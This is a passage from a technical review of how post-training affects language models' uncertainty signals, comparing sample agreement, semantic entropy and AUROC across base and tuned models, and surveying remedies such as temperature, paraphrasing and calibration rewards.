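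How answers are marked could also affect the two models differently. Tomani and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. A longer response has more chances to contain it, for example by mentioning two candidates. In samples of 200 responses per dataset, this method marked 85.0% correct on TriviaQA, where human judges marked 87.5%, and 65.0% on SciQA, where they marked 77.0%. Errors of this size can shift an AUROC by several hundredths, and if one model writes longer responses than the other, the errors won't cancel out when the two are compared.

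### The same comparison with counts and short answers

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, although its purpose was to introduce a new way of clustering responses. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues tested several measures of uncertainty on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave both models the same instruction to answer as briefly as possible, with five examples and a limit of 50 tokens, which reduces the differences in format and length. They drew ten responses per question at temperature 1 and judged correctness from a separate response at temperature 0.1.

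One of their measures, discrete semantic entropy, uses only the number of samples in each cluster and is the closest of the measures to sample agreement. Another, predictive entropy, treats every wording as a different response. Their AUROCs were as follows.

| Dataset | Counts of meanings, base | Counts of meanings, chat | Wordings, base | Wordings, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.788 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
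| SQuAD | 0.798 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.719 |
| NQ-Open | 0.776 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.870 | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.835 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.848 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.741 |

The chat model did worse on four of the five datasets when measured by counts of meanings, with an average difference of 0.023. Raveendran and colleagues give each figure with an uncertainty of 0.02 or 0.03. If those are independent standard errors, the average difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The best guess from these numbers is that tuning causes a small loss, and a large loss on any dataset looks unlikely.

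An AUROC of 0.79 with ten samples means that disagreement among the chat model's samples still helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If tuning had made the samples unanimous on nearly all questions, ties would have kept the AUROC much closer to 0.5. The chat model's average is also not far below the 0.83 of the perfectly calibrated example.

On BioASQ, predictive entropy's score fell from 0.819 to 0.678 after tuning, while the score of the measure based on meanings hardly changed. Looking only at wordings would suggest that tuning had badly damaged the signal. In the experiments by Tomani and colleagues, predictive entropy's score on TriviaQA rose from 0.76 to 0.82, so tuning's effect on measures that include wording is inconsistent even within Llama 2.

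There is much less evidence for later models. Plaut and co-authors (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Probabilities of chat LLMs are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice Q&A*. But they again use token probabilities, and exact probabilities can distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999, which ten samples can't. The slight fall in AUROC in the RLVR run by Ma and colleagues is also for a measure based on one response.

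The reassuring results for agreement itself therefore come from Llama 2. In the MMLU experiment, tuning pushed the newer Llama models towards certainty less than any other family, while Gemma 3 was close to the limit, so Llama 2 could easily be a favourable case. Repeating the ten-sample test on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 with short open-ended answers would show whether it is.

### How a change in accuracy distorts the comparison

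Differences in accuracy also complicate AUROC comparisons, though less obviously than they complicate calibration. AUROC compares the questions a model got right with those it got wrong, and tuning moves questions from one group to the other.

A hypothetical base model answers 100 questions. It gets 40 easy ones right with a 95% vote share. On 30 medium ones, it has a 60% vote share and is right half the time. On 30 hard ones, it has a 30% vote share and is always wrong. Its accuracy is 55% and its AUROC is 0.95. If tuning teaches it to solve the medium questions as reliably as the easy ones, its accuracy rises to 70% and its AUROC to 1, because every right answer now has a higher vote share than every wrong one.

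If tuning also raises the hard questions to the level that the medium ones had before, accuracy rises to 85%. But AUROC falls to 0.91, below where it started, because the only errors left are on questions with a 60% share, which the model gets right half the time. In both cases, answers with a 60% or 95% share are exactly as likely to be correct as they were in the base model. AUROC changed only because the model improved on different questions.

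A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and measure which model's vote shares better separate the first group from the second. That would leave out the questions where tuning changed the result, but one could look at those separately.

Accuracy after rejecting uncertain answers matters more when choosing a model, because it combines the two effects. Tomani and colleagues report that their RLHF model answered 84.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 86.0% when they excluded the 5% of questions with the highest semantic entropy, and to 92.6% when they excluded the top 25%. Out of 1,000 questions, excluding 250 would remove about 100 wrong answers and 150 right ones, reducing the number of errors from 156 to about 55.

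AUARC, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions rejected, summarizes this trade-off across all cut-offs. It was 0.94 for both models on TriviaQA, but on SciQA it was 0.83 for the RLHF model and 0.77 for the base model. In the tests by Raveendran and colleagues, which used counts of meanings, it was lower for the chat model on four of the five datasets and slightly higher on BioASQ. So these scores don't consistently favour base models either.

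This kind of rejection depends on how the questions rank by agreement and needs no calibration. A fixed rule, such as accepting every answer with a 90% vote share, is more fragile. If a developer chose that threshold because 90% of such answers from the base model were right, the same threshold may accept many more errors after tuning, even if the ranking is unchanged.

### Questions where unanimity misleads both kinds of model

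In some tests, agreement is a poor guide for both base and tuned models. Tomani and colleagues used SelfAware, a dataset that pairs answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. Semantic entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.60, both before and after RLHF. When the answerable questions were limited to those the model got wrong, the AUROC was 0.47 in both cases, no better than chance.

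RLHF improved a different signal in the same responses, the number of hedging words like "perhaps". This count separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.69 for the base model and 0.75 for the tuned one. The tuned model averaged 4.8 hedging words on unanswerable questions and 1.9 on answerable ones it got wrong. Counting votes on final answers alone discards this information. However, hedging was almost useless for spotting ordinary errors, with an average AUROC of 0.53 for the RLHF model, so the two signals detect different problems.

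Popular misconceptions, which TruthfulQA tests, are harder still. If most of the pretraining text repeats a myth, most of the base model's samples should repeat it too, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration on that test.

Preference tuning could correct a myth or reinforce it, depending on what the labellers believe. Comparing base and tuned models on TruthfulQA would therefore confound how much tuning raises agreement in general with how many of the benchmark's myths it corrects. A tuned model might look better calibrated on TruthfulQA even if its vote shares are less reliable on everything else.

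### Models whose base versions are not public

The developers of most widely used commercial models don't release the base versions, so base and tuned versions can't be compared. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU for ownership bias. Its confidence in an answer was higher when the answer appeared as its own, by 0.08 with P(True), 0.11 with stated percentages and 0.22 with verbal ratings such as "high". Calibration error also rose, by 0.08 to 0.11.

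This shows that the bias isn't limited to open models. But the experiment concerns stated confidence and changes only how the answer is presented. It doesn't show how often GPT-5.2's samples agree, or whether post-training made them agree more.

Measuring vote shares directly would answer the first of these questions but not the second. Suppose answers with a 95% vote share were right 85% of the time. The 10-point gap might come from preference tuning or reinforcement learning, but it could also come from errors that the model learned in pretraining and repeats in every sample. The service might also sample at a low temperature or add its own instructions, either of which would raise agreement without changing the model's weights. Separating these causes would require sampling the base version under the same conditions.

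A user doesn't need the base version to measure how far to trust agreement in a tuned model. They need questions with known answers, similar to those they plan to ask, and the same prompt, temperature and number of samples that they will use later. If 85 of 100 answers at a given vote share are right, the estimated accuracy is 85%, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. The measurement would have to be repeated when the developer updates the model, since a new round of post-training can change the accuracy at a given vote share.

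## Attempts to make agreement informative again after tuning

If tuning has only exaggerated the differences between the base model's vote shares, a simple transformation should recover the original shares. If tuning has changed which answer gets the most votes, adjusting the shares can lower the model's apparent confidence but can't correct the answer. How well each remedy works is therefore a clue to what tuning did.

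### Sampling at a higher temperature

In the earlier example of sharpening by a power of six, the leading answers to two questions went from 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.994 and 0.999998. Applying a temperature T to whole answers gives

$$\pi_T(a)=\frac{\pi(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/T}},$$

and with T = 6 the two probabilities return to exactly 0.70 and 0.90. A developer doesn't need the base model to find T, because labelled questions show which value makes vote shares match accuracy. But the developer has to sample again at the new temperature. Ten unanimous votes have a share of 1, and 1 to any power is still 1.

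A single temperature can undo the sharpening only if tuning sharpened the answer probabilities equally on every question. Suppose the leading answer had a 70% probability on each of two questions before tuning, and tuning raised the probabilities to the second power on one and the tenth on the other. Sampling at a temperature of 6 would then put the leading answers at 57% and 80%, respectively.

Applying a temperature to the answers also cannot change their order. In another earlier example, tuning raised one answer from 30% of the samples to 96%. At T = 6 that answer still has 63%, so if it is wrong, the vote is still wrong, though the lower share makes the user less confident in it.

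Samplers usually apply temperature to each token. For a one-letter answer, this is the same as applying it to the whole answer, and Slocum and colleagues describe it as an effective correction in that case. In a long solution, it is more likely to cause errors. Suppose the right token at each step has a probability of 0.999, and a hundred wrong tokens split the rest equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of a wrong token from 0.1% to 4.4%. If any wrong token ruins the solution, the chance of getting through 100 tokens falls from 90% to 1%.

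The published tests show this trade-off. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled GPT-3.5 six times per question at several fixed temperatures. Higher temperatures improved AUROC but lowered accuracy. When Dang and colleagues sampled their last fine-tuned checkpoint at a temperature of 1.5, fewer GSM8K questions had success rates near 0 or 1, but average accuracy dropped. Voting can offset some of that loss, because random errors tend to scatter over different answers. Neither experiment directly tested whether a higher temperature makes vote shares match the accuracy of the plurality answer.

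### Asking the question in different words

Repeated samples of one prompt can also agree because of how the question is worded. If a model always answers A to four phrasings of a question and B to two others, samples from any single phrasing are unanimous, but A gets 67% of the votes when all six are sampled equally.

Cox and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of samples among paraphrases of each question. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and ran every experiment five times. They use "calibration" to mean AUROC, which measures discrimination. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, they converted each answer to a vector and measured disagreement by the spread of the vectors. Unlike a vote share, this counts similar answers as partial agreement. The table gives the AUROC with twelve samples per question.

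| Model and dataset | One wording, twelve samples | Six wordings, two samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but closed about half of the gap between it and the chat model. The chat model gained four to five points, with standard deviations between runs below one point. Part of what this model lost in tuning could therefore be recovered without changing its weights. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5, Cox and colleagues found that paraphrasing improved AUROC without reducing accuracy.

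Sampling from several wordings also improved semantic entropy, which is closer to a count of votes, on GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, six samples from six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.803, as good as twelve samples from one wording (0.801). Twelve samples spread over four wordings gave 0.831. The gains on Natural Questions were smaller, from 0.611 to at most 0.633 with twelve samples.

With a single wording, Cox and colleagues found a much larger gap between base and chat than Raveendran and colleagues, who used the same two models and found an average difference of 0.023. Temperature may explain some of this. Cox and colleagues sampled the Llama models at 0.6, which should make an already concentrated chat model unanimous more often, whereas Raveendran and colleagues sampled at 1. The prompts and measures also differed. The sampling method may therefore affect how large the damage from tuning appears.

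Cox and colleagues also cite the share of total variance that comes from differences between wordings as evidence that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model. With two wordings and six samples of each, this share was 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA and 34% for the base model. But their formula includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, which makes the share exactly 50% when all samples are identical. If the chat model is unanimous on more questions, its average will be closer to 50% even if it is no more sensitive, so the AUROC gains are better evidence.

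A developer who has the base model could also use its votes to judge the chat model's answer. This could recover information that the chat model's own votes have lost. But the base model's high AUROCs in the table don't establish that this would work, because they measure how well the base model's samples predict its own errors, and the chat model may fail on different questions.

### Rewarding agreement only on right answers

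Another approach is to train the samples to disagree when they are wrong. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, do this with a method called Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR). For each question the model writes K responses, and a judge decides which are correct and which agree with one another. Let $Q_j$ be 1 if response j is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p_j$ be the fraction of the other responses that agree with it. The reward is

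$$r_j = Q_j+\lambda\left[Q_j\,\hat p_j+(1-Q_j)(1-\hat p_j)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward. The bracketed term gives correct responses a higher reward when they agree with the others, and wrong responses a higher reward when they disagree. Yu and colleagues derive it from the cross-entropy between agreement and correctness, dropping constants. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

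Suppose seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer and one is right. With λ at 1, the right response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 1/7. The method also provides a training signal when all eight are wrong, while ordinary GRPO provides none. If five of the wrong responses agree and the other three are all different, the five get 3/7 each and the three get 1 each, so the update discourages the most common wrong answer.

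The bracket can't replace the correctness reward. For a question on which the right answer has probability p and the wrong answers almost never coincide, its expected value is

$$p^2+(1-p),$$

which is 1 both when the model is always right and when it is always wrong in different ways. Below p = 0.5, a lower chance of being right even increases it. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on this term alone, accuracy on the question set HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

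The combined reward can still be higher for wrong responses than for right ones. With λ at 1.2, a single right response among seven different wrong ones gets a reward of 1, while each wrong one gets 1.2. With λ at 0.8, the right response gets more. This is presumably partly why λ starts low, and it may help explain the loss in accuracy described below.

The group trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, with eight responses per question. They tested the trained models on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and three other datasets, drawing 16 samples per question. They measured confidence as $e^{-SE}$, where SE is semantic entropy. The table gives averages over the four datasets, and "start" means the instruction-tuned model before this training.

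| Model | ECE: start | ECE: RLVR | ECE: CSR | AUROC: start | AUROC: RLVR | AUROC: CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

CSR improved both calibration and discrimination on every model. The gains carried over to the three datasets not used in training, where CSR had a lower ECE than both the starting model and RLVR for all nine model-dataset pairs. CSR's average accuracy over the four datasets was 1.8 points below RLVR's for Llama, 1.0 below for Qwen and about equal for Mistral. The gap was larger on Llama's training task, where accuracy was 27% with CSR and 31% with RLVR.

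This tests agreement directly as a signal, but two scoring choices affect how to read the result. One is the use of $e^{-SE}$ as the confidence measure instead of vote share. If 12 of 16 samples agree and the other four each give a different answer, the vote share is 75% but $e^{-SE}$ is only 40%. The low ECE therefore doesn't show that vote shares are calibrated.

The AUROC calculation counts a question as correct only if at least half its samples are correct. A right answer that wins the vote with 40% of the samples therefore counts as an error. When samples are scattered, confidence is low and the rule marks the question wrong, so the rule itself produces some of the measured discrimination. CSR trains the model to scatter its wrong answers, so it may benefit from the rule more than the other methods do. Scoring the plurality answer instead would show how much of the gain remains.

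Another result supports the distinction between calibration and discrimination. The group fitted a random-forest classifier to turn the similarities among each model's samples into a confidence. With this classifier, the untrained Llama model's ECE fell to 0.029, slightly better than CSR's 0.031, but its AUROC was still lower, at 0.750 compared with 0.792 for CSR. Labelled data can therefore correct calibration after sampling, but CSR changed the samples themselves and made them easier to rank.

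CSR also needs fewer samples. On HotpotQA, the starting Llama model's AUROC rose from 0.69 with eight samples to 0.74 with 32. After CSR it was 0.90 to 0.91 with any number from eight to 32.

In the table, RLVR alone barely changed ECE or AUROC, so the gains from CSR were not a recovery of something RLVR had destroyed. CSR made agreement more informative than it was in the instruction-tuned models, which had already been through post-training. The experiment includes no pretrained base models, so it doesn't show whether CSR restored what earlier tuning had removed or added something new.

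### Preserving diversity during training

Other training methods aim to keep samples varied, on the assumption that collapse is the main problem. Most tests of these methods measure diversity or pass@k rather than agreement.

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty of RLHF and DPO into two parts. One coefficient, α, rewards entropy, and another, β, keeps responses likely under the reference model. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the best policy satisfies

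$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Ordinary tuning sets α equal to β. In the earlier example, where raters split 60–40, raising α alone from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the preferred response's share from 98% to 88%, and raising α to 1 reduces the share to 60%.

In theory, the result is the DPO model at a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses, which avoids the distortion caused by applying temperature token by token. This can sometimes restore a lost plurality. In the earlier example, with six routes to answer A and a single, more likely route to B, sharpening the distribution over whole responses made B the most common answer. Flattening it again would restore A's plurality, but not if the reward itself had moved the model towards B.

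Slocum and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters on the multiple-choice sets MMLU and TruthfulQA, which is the closest test to a vote share. DPO had a higher ECE than the supervised model it started from. Soft Preference Learning lowered the ECE, and with enough entropy brought it below the starting model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. But adjusting token temperature does no harm when answers are one letter long, so this test doesn't show the method's main advantage.

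On maths problems, the group measured best-of-N accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if the best of N attempts is correct. On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, the method beat standard DPO by 10 points and DPO with a higher token temperature by 4. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Like pass@k, best-of-N accuracy is weak evidence about how accurate votes among samples are.

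Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, from Lochab and colleagues, changes GRPO so that it spreads probability evenly over the correct solutions to a problem. If $Z$ is the total probability of correct responses, $q$ their distribution and $u$ the uniform distribution over them, it maximizes

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q).$$

In practice, the method gives larger updates to correct responses that the model considers unlikely and smaller ones to those it already favours, keeping the total the same. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, with GRPO as the comparison, the results were:

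| Model | Single sample, GRPO | Single sample, uniform-correct | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, uniform-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The correct solutions also became more varied in the equations they used. Lochab and colleagues report no test of whether agreement predicts correctness, and there is no particular reason to expect a large improvement, because the method treats scattered and unanimous wrong answers alike. Spreading probability among correct solutions with the same final answer also doesn't change that answer's vote share. The method is therefore compatible with CSR, because it varies the reasoning, while CSR makes the final answers agree when they are right.

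Dang and colleagues keep the training objective unchanged and average the weights of the last fine-tuned checkpoint with those of an early one, usually from the end of the first epoch. The averaged model had a higher average success rate and fewer questions on which it almost always or almost never succeeded. They did not get both improvements by changing the temperature. On MATH500, the averaged version of Gemma-2-2B did 5 to 7% better when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many samples, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

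This is evidence that late fine-tuning had turned some correct plurality answers into incorrect ones, which applying a temperature to the answers could not have reversed. The averaged model is also more accurate on a single attempt, so part of its gain in voting accuracy is unrelated to diversity. The experiment does not establish whether its vote shares are also better indicators of correctness.

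### Training a separate confidence

Ma and colleagues propose a decoupled method in which the model writes its answer and then states a confidence. They argue that a single reward combining correctness and calibration creates a conflict in an overconfident model, because raising the probability of right responses tends to raise confidence too, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method therefore applies the correctness reward only to the solution tokens and a calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The target confidence is a weighted average of the response's own correctness and the fraction of correct responses in its group. With equal weights and six correct responses out of eight, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

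With the decoupled method, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 on five maths benchmarks. The GRPO-trained model, whose confidence had risen towards certainty during training, averaged 57.4% and 0.372 when asked to state its confidence. RLCR, which puts both goals in one reward, achieved a similar ECE of 0.139 but an accuracy of 56.5%. On AIME 2024, the decoupled method had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.556 for the GRPO model's stated confidence.

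The group didn't test whether these gains extend to sample agreement. The solution tokens still get the usual GRPO reward, so the method adds nothing to discourage the model from repeating a wrong answer. But the results suggest that a model whose samples have become too uniform can still learn to recognize its likely errors. The information it needs to do this may already have been in the model, or it may have come from the correctness labels used to train the confidence.

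### Looking beneath unanimous answers

When all samples agree, vote share and semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the model's logits instead, the raw token scores that a model turns into probabilities. They score each response by

$$E=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z(x_t),$$

where T is now the number of tokens and $z(x_t)$ is the logit of the token the model chose at step t. The score for a cluster is the sum of its responses' energies divided by the total number of samples. For unanimous answers it is simply their average, and a lower value is supposed to mean greater confidence.

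They tested this on two tuned models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, using TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions. The figures in the table are AUROCs, except those under "Right when unanimous", which give the share of unanimous answers that were correct.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Right when unanimous | Semantic Energy, unanimous only |
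|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 56% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 75% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 77% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 86% | 0.658 |

Qwen3-8B was wrong on 44% of the Chinese questions where all its samples agreed. Across all the unanimous questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the method's 0.667 is a real improvement, though it still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in a third of pairs. The method doesn't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the answers unchanged, but it needs the logits, which someone who sees only the model's text doesn't have.

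Energy also has a theoretical problem, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same two probabilities as logits of 3 and 1, 88% and 12%. The cross-entropy loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that logits aren't strictly energies, and attribute their usefulness to side effects of initialization and regularization. The level could therefore carry different information in another model.

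Their main comparison is with semantic entropy alone, which is zero by definition on questions where all samples agree. Simpler signals based on token probabilities, such as token entropy, also vary among those questions, so beating semantic entropy there doesn't show that logits contain information that probabilities lack.
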